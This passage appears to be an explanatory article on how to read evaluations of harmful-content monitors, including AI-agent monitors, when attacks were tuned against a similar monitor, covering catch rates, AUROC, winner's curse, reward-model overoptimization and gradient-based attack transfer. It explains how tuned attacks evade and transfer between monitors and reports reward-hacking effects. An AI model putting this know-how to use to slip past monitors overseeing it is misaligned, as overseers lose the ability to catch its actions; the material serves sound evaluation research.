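# How to read monitor evaluations when the attacks were tuned against a similar monitor

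## What a monitor's score measures

A monitor is a system that reads inputs or behaviour and flags what looks harmful. Banks use monitors to catch cloned voices on phone calls, websites use them to find hate speech, and AI developers use them to watch what their own models do. To learn how good a monitor is, evaluators usually run it on an attack set, a fixed collection of harmful cases, and count how many it flags. In many attack sets, somebody has tuned the cases by altering them until a monitor failed to flag them. The monitor whose feedback guided the tuning is the target monitor, and the monitor that gets the score is the evaluated monitor. The two may be the same system, closely related or unrelated, and the score means something different in each situation.

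A 2024 competition in detecting fake speech, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), is a good example. Outside contributors cloned speakers' voices, queried a few detectors to see how well the clones got through, and used the results to tune their speech generators. Those detectors included two well-known designs, AASIST and RawNet2. The organisers then used the finished recordings to score a baseline detector of each design, alongside the competing teams' entries. The AASIST baseline had an equal error rate (a summary of mistakes, where lower is better) of 29.12%, and the RawNet2 baseline had 36.04%. The best entry under the same training-data rules had 8.61%.

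Part of the 20-point gap between AASIST and the winner is probably a difference in quality, but the contributors had also practised on a close relative of the AASIST baseline, with the same design and with training speech from the same sources. The organisers mention no practice on anything like the winning entry, which combined several detectors. They attribute the baselines' weak results to recordings made outside a studio and to more advanced attacks. That would explain why two designs that did well in earlier editions did badly here, but not why 26 of the 31 competing entries beat AASIST on the same recordings. Similarity to the practice target can't fully explain the results either, since five entries did worse than AASIST. With only one attack set, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from each cause.

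The problem is a live one for monitors of AI agents too, as *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) found in November.

### Thresholds and error rates

Suppose a monitor gives each case a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and evaluators test it on 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless cases. The counts in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Catch rate | Harmless cases flagged (of 1,000) | False alarm rate |
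|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 40% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 70% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 90% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 97 | 97% | 300 | 30% |

The monitor flags every case that scores above the threshold. The catch rate is the share of attacks it flags, the miss rate is the share of attacks it doesn't flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, so the operator has to choose between catching more attacks and having fewer false alarms. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a threshold of 0.5 would produce 100,000 false alarms a day and a threshold of 0.7 would produce 20,000.

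Two common measures don't require choosing a threshold. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false alarm rate are equal. For the invented monitor, that threshold is 0.5 and the EER is 10%. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots catch rate against false alarm rate as the threshold falls. More simply, it is the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless case in which the harmful case has the higher score; *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) gives the formula. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.95, so the invented monitor ranks about 95,000 of its 100,000 pairs correctly. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

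*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025), done for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used these measures on detectors of AI-written text and added the catch rate at a 10% false alarm rate. NIST's (2026) plan for the follow-up challenge uses AUROC and the Brier score to measure how well detectors recognise AI text. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth. The plan lists no catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate, so readers of the results need to know what AUROC leaves out.

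### Good rankings and poor catch rates

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use works at only one, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes. AUROC is also insensitive at low false alarm rates, according to *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2026), and that is where most operators want to work. A catch rate at one fixed false alarm rate leaves out performance at every other threshold. As a compromise, the hyperspectral paper uses an AUROC with a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to low false alarm rates.

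The two kinds of measure can give very different results for the same detector. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of real and AI-generated images. One detector had an AUROC of about 0.92 on the output of one image generator, but caught 35% of those images at its default threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods that look for unusual activity inside a language model and are trained without labelled attacks. On Ministral 8B, One-Class SVM ranked fifth by AUROC (0.829) but first by catch rate at 5% false alarms (69.4%). On LLaMA3 8B, its AUROC was nearly the same (0.841), but its catch rate was 18.5%.

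The EER doesn't show how well a detector works at a threshold fixed in advance, because the evaluator chooses the EER's threshold afterwards, using the correct labels. The best entry in the open section of ASVspoof 5, where teams could use outside training data, had an EER of 2.59%, but it accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, with high values meaning genuine speech, and the fixed threshold was below 0. The organisers had encouraged calibrated scores but not required them. This calibration fault is fairly easy to fix, but a reader who saw only the EER would not know about it.

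Suppose the attacker in the invented example now rewords each of the 70 flagged attacks until it scores just below the operator's threshold of 0.7. The catch rate falls from 70% to zero. The AUROC falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, because the reworded attacks still score higher than the 980 harmless cases below the threshold. The EER stays at exactly 10%, because at a threshold of 0.5 the monitor still flags the same 90 attacks and 100 harmless cases.

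The operator could catch the reworded attacks by lowering the threshold a little, but the attacker can then reword them again. Each reduction also flags more harmless cases, up to a tenth of them by the time the threshold reaches 0.5. How far the attacker can lower the score depends on how the score responds to rewording and on the search budget, meaning the number of attempts, queries or optimization steps the attacker can use. You can't infer either from the AUROC on the original attack set. Two monitors could both reach 0.95 on that set even if one responds to what the attacks do and the other to a few telltale words that anybody could replace.

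### Where attack sets come from

Some attack sets collect things people really did, such as posts scraped from Twitter or hate forums. For others, people write the cases on request, sometimes testing them against a classifier they are trying to fool. Language models now generate many of the rest. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) drew on several of these sources to build *ToxiGen*, a set of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half hateful and half benign. They gathered human-written examples, partly from hate forums and Reddit, and used them to prompt GPT-3, which produced 260,012 statements by ordinary sampling.

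They tuned the other 14,174 statements using feedback from a target monitor, HateBERT, which classifies offensive language. As GPT-3 generated each statement, their search procedure kept ten candidate wordings and ranked them by the probability GPT-3 assigned to the wording and how strongly HateBERT favored the wrong answer, weighted equally. In a comparison on 125 prompts, HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the tuned statements and 16.8% of the ordinary ones.

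The tuning also changed what the statements meant. Human raters agreed that 67.7% of the ordinary statements from hateful prompts were hateful, but only 40.3% of the tuned ones. Some of the text that got past HateBERT was no longer hateful, and an evaluator who labelled it by its prompt would wrongly count it as a miss. A higher evasion rate is only meaningful after someone has checked that the text is still harmful.

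Evaluators can make a test set depend on one monitor without rewriting any cases, just by keeping the ones that monitor got wrong. To avoid this, Gushchin and colleagues chose the hardest images in REALIS without using any detector's predictions.

### Why evaluators tune against a stand-in

The obvious way to test a monitor against tuned attacks is to tune them on that monitor, but evaluators often use a stand-in, partly to reduce the work. Tuning requires a score for every attempted attack, and the evaluator would have to repeat the search for every monitor in the comparison. ASVspoof 5 had 54 participants, and its organisers could hardly have asked the contributors to clone voices again for each one.

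Sometimes the evaluator lacks the access needed to tune attacks against the target monitor. The search behind ToxiGen needs a classifier's probabilities, and AI2's Delphi, one of the systems that Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted to fool, did not provide any. They tuned on OpenAI's content filter instead and used the results against Delphi. In the NIST pilot, the teams generating text could see on a leaderboard how NIST's own baseline detector had rated it. NIST then passed the text to other teams, whose detectors had to distinguish it from human writing. The generating teams could thus practise on NIST's detector in place of the ones they had not seen.

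An operator may also want to keep the real monitor hidden, since every answer to a query reveals a little about where the threshold lies. Competition organisers worry about the opposite leak, in which defenders learn about the attacks. Wang and colleagues withheld the data protocols behind the attacks and the stand-in detectors from the competing teams, and NIST's 2026 plan keeps the test set hidden throughout the evaluation.

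These are sensible reasons, and an evaluator with a fixed budget may have no better option. But the score from such a test depends on both the monitor being tested and the monitor the attacks were tuned against.

### Three quantities behind one number

A little notation helps here. Let C(M, S) be the share of the attacks in a set S that monitor M flags at its stated threshold. Let A(T, k) be the attacks that a given search method finds against a target monitor T with a search budget of k. A report that gives "the catch rate" of monitor M may then mean any of these:

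- **C(M, P)**, the catch rate on a named population P of attacks, for example all the fraudulent calls a bank recorded last year.
- **C(M, A(M, k))**, the catch rate against direct attacks, which somebody tuned on M itself with budget k.
- **C(M, A(T, k))**, the catch rate against transferred attacks, which somebody tuned on another monitor T.

The population figure is the right one for an operator who will face the same population that was tested. That condition is hard to meet. Gushchin and colleagues tested a ready-made detector called RINE that reached an AUROC of 97.34% on GenImage, an older set of AI-generated images. On the hardest processed images in REALIS, it got 44.3%, which is worse than guessing.

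The score on direct attacks measures how well the monitor catches an attacker who can practise on it. It should be reported with the number of attempts allowed, because catching 80% of attacks after ten attempts each is a far weaker result than catching 80% after ten thousand. The score also depends on the search method, since a poor search makes any monitor look better than it is.

The figure for transferred attacks depends on all of that and on how similar T and M are. If they are very similar, it will tend to be close to the figure for direct attacks. If they have little in common, M may catch nearly everything, and a reader can't tell from the figure whether that is because M is a strong monitor or because nobody has looked for its weaknesses yet.

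Published scores sometimes combine these quantities. Chen and colleagues average their catch rates over three categories: requests for harmful content, ToxiGen, and attacks pooled from eight algorithms. About 5% of ToxiGen consists of statements tuned on HateBERT, which has little in common with the monitors they compare. The average ranks methods fairly on that mixture, but it doesn't measure the catch rate against any particular attacker.

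The same distinctions apply to error rates, and they affect how to read the 20-point gap between the AASIST baseline and the winner in ASVspoof 5. The baseline faced attacks tuned on another AASIST detector, among others, so its 29.12% is probably not far from what direct attacks with the same effort would have produced. The winner's 8.61% comes from transferred attacks, and it is unknown how similar the detectors they were tuned on were to the winner. The competition did not measure the winner's error rate against attacks tuned on the winner itself.

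## How choosing attacks against one monitor shifts the scores

Suppose two monitors, A and B, catch ordinary attacks equally well. An evaluator writes many candidate attacks, keeps the ones that A rates least suspicious, and tests both monitors on those. B will look better than A, and a simple model shows by how much.

### Two equally good monitors

In the model, each candidate attack gets one suspicion score from A and one from B. Across all candidates, each monitor's scores follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two scores have a correlation of r. If r is 0, A's score gives no information about B's, and if r is 1, the two scores are identical. Each monitor flags every candidate it scores above −1.28, which is 90% of them.

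The evaluator now draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the lowest score from A, which is called best-of-n selection with n = 100. This is a weak form of search because nobody rewrites the candidates. The lowest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is still −2.51 on average, so A's expected score falls by 2.51.

How far B's score falls depends on r. For any candidate, the model implies

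B = r × A + √(1 − r²) × E

where E is another standard normal variable, independent of A. Picking the candidate with the lowest A does nothing to E, which still averages 0. B's expected score therefore falls by r times 2.51, or 1.25 when r is 0.5. The variance of B's score becomes (1 − r²) + r²V, where V is the variance of the lowest A score, about 0.18 for 100 candidates. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, uses the same two formulas in a method for searching large collections of vectors, and credits them to the statisticians David and Galambos.

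B's catch rate is the probability that its score still exceeds −1.28. Numerical integration gives these values:

| Correlation r | Lowest of 10 | Lowest of 100 | Lowest of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 51% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 4% | 0.07% |
| 1 (A itself) | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |

You can check the bottom row by hand. A flags the chosen candidate only if it would have flagged every candidate in the batch, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power of the batch size (10, 100 or 1,000). For r = 0.5 and 100 candidates, B's scores have a mean of −1.25, almost exactly at the threshold, so B flags about half. For r = 0.9, assuming B's scores are normally distributed gives nearly 5%. The exact figure is 4%, and the two differ because the lowest of 100 draws doesn't quite follow a normal distribution.

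B's quality is the same in every row, since it always catches 90% of unselected attacks. The 51% is also correct, because B does miss 49% of the attacks in that set. But an evaluator who compared it with A's 0.003% and concluded that B was the better monitor would be wrong, since choosing the attacks against B would have reversed the result. A worse monitor can even outscore a better one. A third monitor that caught only 80% of unselected attacks, and whose scores had no correlation with A's, would still catch 80% of the selected ones, compared with B's 51%.

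Searching more candidates widens the differences, but slowly. A's expected score falls by 1.54 with 10 candidates, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats candidates as independent draws, but a real search usually involves rewriting the best attempts, which can push A's score much lower. The model also gives both monitors the same spread of scores and assumes that all candidates are equally harmful. That last assumption is often wrong. For example, many of the statements that Hartvigsen and colleagues tuned against HateBERT were no longer hateful.

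The assumption of normal distributions matters most for extreme cases. When r is 0.5, both monitors rarely give the same candidate a very low score under the model. But two real monitors with that overall correlation might share one serious blind spot, such as a language that neither can read. A search that found it would defeat both, and B's catch rate would be far below 51%.

The value of r also has to be measured among candidates that compete with each other. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a similar problem with judges, which are language models used to grade answers. A judge's scores can track quality well across a whole dataset because they separate easy prompts from hard ones, yet fail to rank four answers to the same prompt. In the paper's example, the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but a judge that gives all four the top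 score picks at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74. Similarly, two monitors might both score requests about explosives as more suspicious than requests about tax, yet differ on which of 100 wordings of a single request is the least suspicious. Pooling all the requests would then give a value of r that is too high for predicting B's catch rate.

### Shared weakness, A's own weakness and chance

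A candidate may get a low score from A because it exploits a weakness that B shares or one that only A has. The low score may also be due to chance, in which case the candidate would score higher if A were run again.

Suppose that A's score is the sum of three independent parts, one for each reason, with variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. B's score has the same structure and includes the same shared part, but B has its own peculiarities and its own chance errors. The correlation between the two is then 0.5. When the evaluator keeps the lowest of 100 candidates, the expected fall of 2.51 divides in proportion to the variances:

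- **Shared weakness** accounts for 1.25, and this is the part that lowers B's score as well.
- **A's own weakness** accounts for 0.75. It is real, and anyone who practises on A can use it, but it has no effect on B.
- **Chance** accounts for 0.50, and it disappears when A scores the same attacks a second time.

An evaluator can separate these parts by scoring the chosen attacks once more with A and once with B. On A's second scoring, its average rises from −2.51 to −2.01 and its catch rate rises from 0.003% to 15%. B's average is −1.25, and it catches 51%. The gap between 0.003% and 15% is an artefact of scoring A only once. The remaining gap, between 15% and 51%, comes from weaknesses found by searching against A but not B.

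A classifier that always gives the same score to the same input has no chance part in this sense. Language models used as judges often have one, or something much like it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) showed judges pairs of answers in both orders, and reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of the pairs (78.8% for the judge from Google's Gemma family). Some of this is a steady preference for one position, which isn't random, but it has much the same effect on a single result if the evaluator shows each pair once, in a random order. Chance can also do harm in practice, because an attacker who can keep trying and only needs to get through once benefits when a monitor's scores vary on the same input.

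*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores of a group of judges can't be used to detect an error that all of them make. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. For monitors, this means that low scores from both A and B could come from a common blind spot or from text that isn't harmful. Adding monitors with the same blind spot doesn't help distinguish the two. That requires checking the text another way, such as by asking human raters or running the code.

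### The winner's curse

Statisticians call the chance part the winner's curse, a term from auctions. If several bidders estimate the value of the same thing, the highest bidder probably overestimated it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites figures from a review. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled \$900 million and the second-highest bids \$370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, the average winning bid was \$10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some of the profit theory predicted. More bidders means more estimates to pick the highest from, just as a larger n means more candidates to pick the lowest from.

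*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, lists three definitions of the winner's curse. The one that fits here is the difference between the estimate for the selected option and that option's true average. Another compares the estimate with the average of the option that is truly best, which matters more to someone who wants to know what they missed. In a monitor evaluation, the selected option is the attack with the lowest score, so the curse makes A look weaker than it is.

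Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. When someone picks the best-looking of K candidates, its measured score exceeds its true score on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. κ is 1.03 for K = 4 and 2.51 for K = 100. In the example above, 80% of the variance in A's scores is real and σ is 1, so the formula gives 0.2 × 2.51 = 0.50, which is the amount that disappeared when A scored the attacks again.

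Hu and Tang tested the idea on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, a Qwen model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of test items, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items. In a preregistered study, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points above their true accuracy when the loop used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256. For changes kept in the first generation with 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 their formula predicted. The errors were larger in individual settings, one of which had an overstatement of 1.9 points against a predicted 5.9. The formula doesn't strictly apply to later generations, because they reuse the same items.

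The overstatement can also be larger than the formula suggests if the evaluator keeps only candidates that pass a test. Hu and Tang give the example of a single change that makes things worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. Its measured effect is unbiased before selection, but in the cases where the change looks like an improvement and is kept, the measurement is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. An evaluator who writes one version of each attack and discards those that A flags selects in the same way, and so do benchmark builders who keep only the questions that a panel of models got wrong.

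### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists have had a closely related problem with brain scans. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. They checked the 134 functional brain imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42%) contained at least one such analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. The distortion may have been small or may not have affected the main claim, so they didn't conclude that all of these papers were wrong.

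To show how large it could be, they analysed scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select brain locations that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier could apparently tell which task a person was doing more than 90% of the time, but the results were just as good when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

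The training and test runs were properly separate, but the researchers had mistakenly used the test runs earlier to help decide which locations to include. Once they selected locations using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%, which is chance. On the real scans, accuracy at identifying the task also fell to chance, while accuracy at identifying the type of object fell to about 75%. The original task finding was therefore an artefact, and the object finding was real but exaggerated, but the first analysis gave no sign of this difference.

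A second demonstration is even closer to the comparison of A and B. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in two conditions, and chose the region's boundary using only data from the first condition and a control. Because of this selection, the region often seemed more active in the first condition than in the second when they analysed the same data again. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a correct test would give about five.

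The usual remedy is to select with one set of data and measure with another. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example of the problem in which neurons are grouped by their activity at the start of an experiment. The neurons with low initial activity seem to become more active afterwards, just as the attacks that A scored lowest would get higher scores if A scored them again.

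Having A score the chosen attacks again solves only part of the problem. It removes the effect of chance but not the effect of A's own weakness to those attacks, so the comparison with B, which has faced only transferred attacks, is still unfair. Brain researchers can fix their analysis with a second set of scans, but a monitor evaluator would need a second set of attacks.

### Twenty-five reward models

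The best direct test of the model's main prediction comes from reward models. A reward model scores a language model's output by how much people would probably like it, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to pick its best answer. Choosing the output with the highest reward is the same operation as choosing the attack that a monitor scores as least suspicious.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much two reward models can differ when only the random numbers used in training differ. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The random seed determined each model's starting parameters and which part of the training text it read. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which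 gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and writing summaries that were consistent with their source.

On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The XL models for TL;DR, for example, matched human preferences 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then used each model to choose the best of n outputs and scored that choice with the others. Some of the others shared the selecting model's pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, while the rest came from a different pretraining run. The table gives the average reward for the largest n, which was 64 for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness.

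| Task and model size | One random output | Scored by the selecting model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| TL;DR, large | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| TL;DR, XL | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness, base | 0.66 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Helpfulness, large | 0.73 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Helpfulness, XL | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

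In every row, the selecting model scored its own choices most favorably, models with the same pretraining scored them slightly less favorably, and models with different pretraining scored them less favorably still. The gaps didn't shrink as the models got bigger.

In the two-monitor model, B's score moves r times as far as A's, so the ratio of the two rises estimates r. For TL;DR at XL size, the selecting model's score rose by 2.21, from 0.67 to 2.88, while the score from models with different pretraining rose by 1.68, or 76% as much. Across the six rows, the ratio is between 74% and 81% for different pretraining and between 89% and 94% for the same pretraining. The ratio hardly depends on the number of candidates, as the two-monitor model predicts. For TL;DR at XL size, it was 76% with two candidates and with 64, and elsewhere it fell by at most about three points. This estimate of the correlation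 is rough because it assumes that all the models' scores have the same spread, but the models had the same training procedure and each took a turn in every role.

These correlations are high, as expected for models that differ only in their seeds, but the effect on a catch rate would still be large. In the two-monitor model with 100 candidates, a monitor with r = 0.8 catches 15% of the chosen attacks, while the target monitor catches almost none. Both catch 90% of ordinary attacks, but you could infer little about that rate from either result on the chosen attacks.

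Models with different pretraining also agreed less often about which output was best. At XL size, two TL;DR models chose the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases when they had the same pretraining, and in 40% when they didn't. Two models picking at random would agree about 6% of the time.

### Why equal accuracy didn't help

In the two-monitor model, A and B each catch 90% of ordinary attacks whatever the value of r. Because accuracy only counts errors, two equally accurate monitors can be wrong on the same cases or on entirely different ones. The 25 TL;DR models at XL size each got nearly 29% of human preferences wrong, so they could differ widely in which ones they got wrong.

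Selection then concentrates on those differences. A test set consists mostly of typical outputs, whereas best-of-n picks the output with the highest score, which may be high because the output is very good or because the reward model overrates it. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the result to underspecification, meaning that the training data allow many solutions that work equally well on similar data but differ elsewhere. They also trained language models directly on the reward scores, which is a stronger kind of search than picking from a list. As training went on, the reward models' rankings of the outputs diverged further, especially when the language model was allowed to move far from its starting point.

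*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reached a compatible result. The most accurate reward model did not always improve a language model the most. Training with a reward model built on Gemma-2B produced the largest rise in that reward model's own score, but true reward did not rise with it because the reward model was inaccurate.

Some of the agreement between models also comes from shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models into an ensemble and used its average score to choose outputs. A larger reward model rated the chosen TL;DR summaries above ordinary ones 90.0% of the time when the five XL models had different pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single model chose the summaries. Different pretraining helped but didn't remove the errors that all five models shared. When the researchers trained assistants on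 the Helpfulness scores, about half of the answers became lists, compared with around 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries trained on the TL;DR scores doubled in length. No member of the ensemble penalized either habit, so scoring the outputs with another member would not have revealed the problem.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues had been more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The models in each ensemble differed only in fine-tuning, yet with cautious ways of combining the five scores, such as taking the lowest, they saw no decline in true quality even when choosing the best of 12,500 outputs. But they measured true quality with a larger reward model, which had also labelled the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and looked for odd behaviour by hand, so their finding of shared errors is more relevant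 to real monitors, whose designers don't have a perfect source of labels to train on.

### Base models and judge families

The 2023 experiment changed only the seeds, but real monitors also differ in the language model they start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. They used each reward model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma versions did, and words about love and friendship lower.

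The difference between the Gemma and Llama versions was largest at the start of training and narrowed until about a third of the way through. With one dataset, bringing them close together took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and in a further test, models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many. An attacker who tuned text against the Gemma version could therefore be exploiting preferences that the Llama version doesn't have, even though the developer trained both on the same data.

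*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found nearly the opposite for a different kind of bias, in which a short phrase at the beginning of a text affects its score. The base models started with different preferences, but the reward models all became similar after training. Both findings can be right, because training data that push strongly in one direction will give every model the same bias, while each model keeps what it learned in pretraining on matters the data hardly cover. A search could then find shared weaknesses where the data push strongly and separate ones where the data are sparse, so knowing that two monitors have different base models isn't enough to estimate r.

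Scores can also depend on which model wrote the text being scored. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models on answers that eight language models gave to 977 prompts, and found that reward models lean slightly towards the output of their own base model. In *Who Judges Matters*, every family of judges tested gave extra support to answers from its own family. Much of this effect seems to come from familiarity, since it shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for the probability each judge assigned to the text. The choice of model to write the attacks can therefore favour some monitors over others before anyone has selected any attacks.

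Two papers tested whether the gains from tuning against one judge carry over to others. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tuned prompts for ethical reasoning, once with a judge from the same family and once with a judge from another, and then compared the main judge's verdict with a third judge's. In one comparison, the gap between the two verdicts was 0.80 with the same-family judge and 0.46 with the other. In a second comparison, the gaps were 0.57 and −0.21. The gaps differed probably because the prompts had partly adapted to one family's reading of the instructions. The paper covers only this kind of reasoning task, so its numbers may not be typical.

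*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to guide two competing methods for improving prompts and to score the results. One method scored 4.68 and the other 4.50. The paper then took ten prompts from each method and had judges from other model families rescore the same answers. The first method stayed ahead with every judge, which suggests that its advantage was mostly real, or at least that all the judges shared any error behind it.

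Only a check that doesn't depend on judges can separate those two possibilities, and such a check exists for code. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had several judges choose among 16 solutions to programming problems and used unit tests to see which solutions worked. Judges from different model families gave their chosen solutions higher marks than the tests justified. This inflation also depended heavily on the instructions. The Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many solutions under a strict wording and accepted far too many under a lenient wording that differed by one word. An evaluator who changes the prompt of a target monitor's model may therefore have a noticeably different monitor with the same parameters.

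## Why attacks carry over between monitors

In the two-monitor model, B's score falls r times as far as A's, but the model doesn't explain why r is high for some pairs of monitors and low for others. Most research on that question has been about image classifiers. In the early 2010s, researchers found that small changes to an image's pixels, often invisible to people, could make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer. These altered images, known as adversarial examples, often fooled other classifiers too, which researchers call transfer.

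Papers on transfer usually call the model that the attacker practised on the "source" or "surrogate" and the model being scored the "target". This section instead calls the first the "target monitor" and the second the "evaluated monitor".

### One small step against A

If a monitor's suspicion score changes smoothly as the attacker alters the input, the score has a gradient, which lists its rate of change for each feature the attacker can alter. The gradient points in the direction in which suspicion rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. To lower monitor A's score as much as possible with a step of size e, the attacker moves directly against A's gradient, g_A. The score then falls by about e × L_A, where L_A is the length of g_A.

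The same step changes B's score too. To a first approximation, the change is the dot product of the step with B's gradient, g_B, so B's score falls by about

e × (g_A · g_B) / L_A = e × L_B × cos θ

Here L_B is the length of B's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine of θ is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine is negative, the step raises B's suspicion score.

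For example, suppose two monitors, A and B, score emails for fraud using two features: mentions of money and urgency of tone. A's gradient is (2, 0), so only money affects its score. B's gradient is (3, 4), so both features affect its score. The gradients have lengths 2 and 5 and a dot product of 6, so their cosine is 6/10, or 0.6. Both monitors give an email a score of 0.85 and flag anything above 0.7. The attacker takes a step of size 0.1.

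| Attack | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 (flagged) | 0.85 (flagged) |
| Tuned on A | 0.65 (missed) | 0.55 (missed) |
| Tuned on B | 0.73 (flagged) | 0.35 (missed) |

The attack tuned on A gets past B, but not vice versa. The angle between their gradients is the same either way, but B's gradient is two and a half times as long as A's, so even a step poorly aligned with it changes B's score a lot. Attacks can transfer just as unevenly between detectors of fake speech.

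The cosine is the share of a direct attack's effect that carries over to the other monitor. The attack tuned on A lowers B's score by 0.30, compared with 0.50 for a direct attack on B. The attack tuned on B lowers A's score by 0.12, compared with 0.20 for a direct attack on A. Both ratios equal the cosine, 0.6. The cosine therefore has the same role as r in the two-monitor model, and it equals r if scores are weighted sums of independent features with equal variance.

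The approximation works for small steps and for scores that change at a fairly steady rate. A long search recalculates the gradient many times, and the later steps may follow local variations in A's score that B's score doesn't share. Text is a harder case because replacing a word is a jump rather than a small step.

### Gradient size, alignment and stability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and identified three factors that affect transfer:

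- **The size of the evaluated model's gradient.** The larger it is, the more damage a small change can do.
- **The alignment of the two gradients**, which the cosine measures.
- **The stability of the source model.** If its scores change a lot when somebody retrains it on a new sample of the same data, an attack may exploit an accident of one training run and fail elsewhere.

They tested these factors on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained a simple and a complex version of six types of model, including logistic regression, small neural networks and random forests, with similar accuracy on ordinary images. They trained the source models and the evaluated models on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated everything ten times.

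Among the methods that could be attacked directly, the complex version had larger gradients and was easier to fool. Attacks tuned on the simple version fooled other models more often than attacks tuned on the complex one. As the derivation predicts, the more closely two models' gradients aligned, the larger the share of a direct attack's effect that carried over. Attacks transferred about as well when the source model had seen only a fifth of the training images, so an attacker may need little more than a small sample of similar data.

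Results were much the same for detectors of malicious Android apps, tested at a 0.5% false alarm rate against an attacker who could add up to 30 features to an app. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were the exception. On the digits, attacks tuned on most other models could fool them. These attacks changed almost every pixel slightly, so they were likely to cross a decision threshold in every tree. For example, one tree distinguished an 8 from a 9 by checking whether a pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack raised it from 0 to 0.028. The app attacks changed only a few features, and the forests were much more robust to them.

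Attacks that evade the source monitor by a wide margin transfer better than attacks that barely evade it, so an evaluator who stops tuning at the first success will tend to make other monitors look stronger than they are. Tuning on a smooth stand-in can also work better than attacking the evaluated monitor directly, because the search is less likely to get stuck. A monitor that withstands a direct attack may therefore still be vulnerable to transferred ones.

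### Fragile features in shared data

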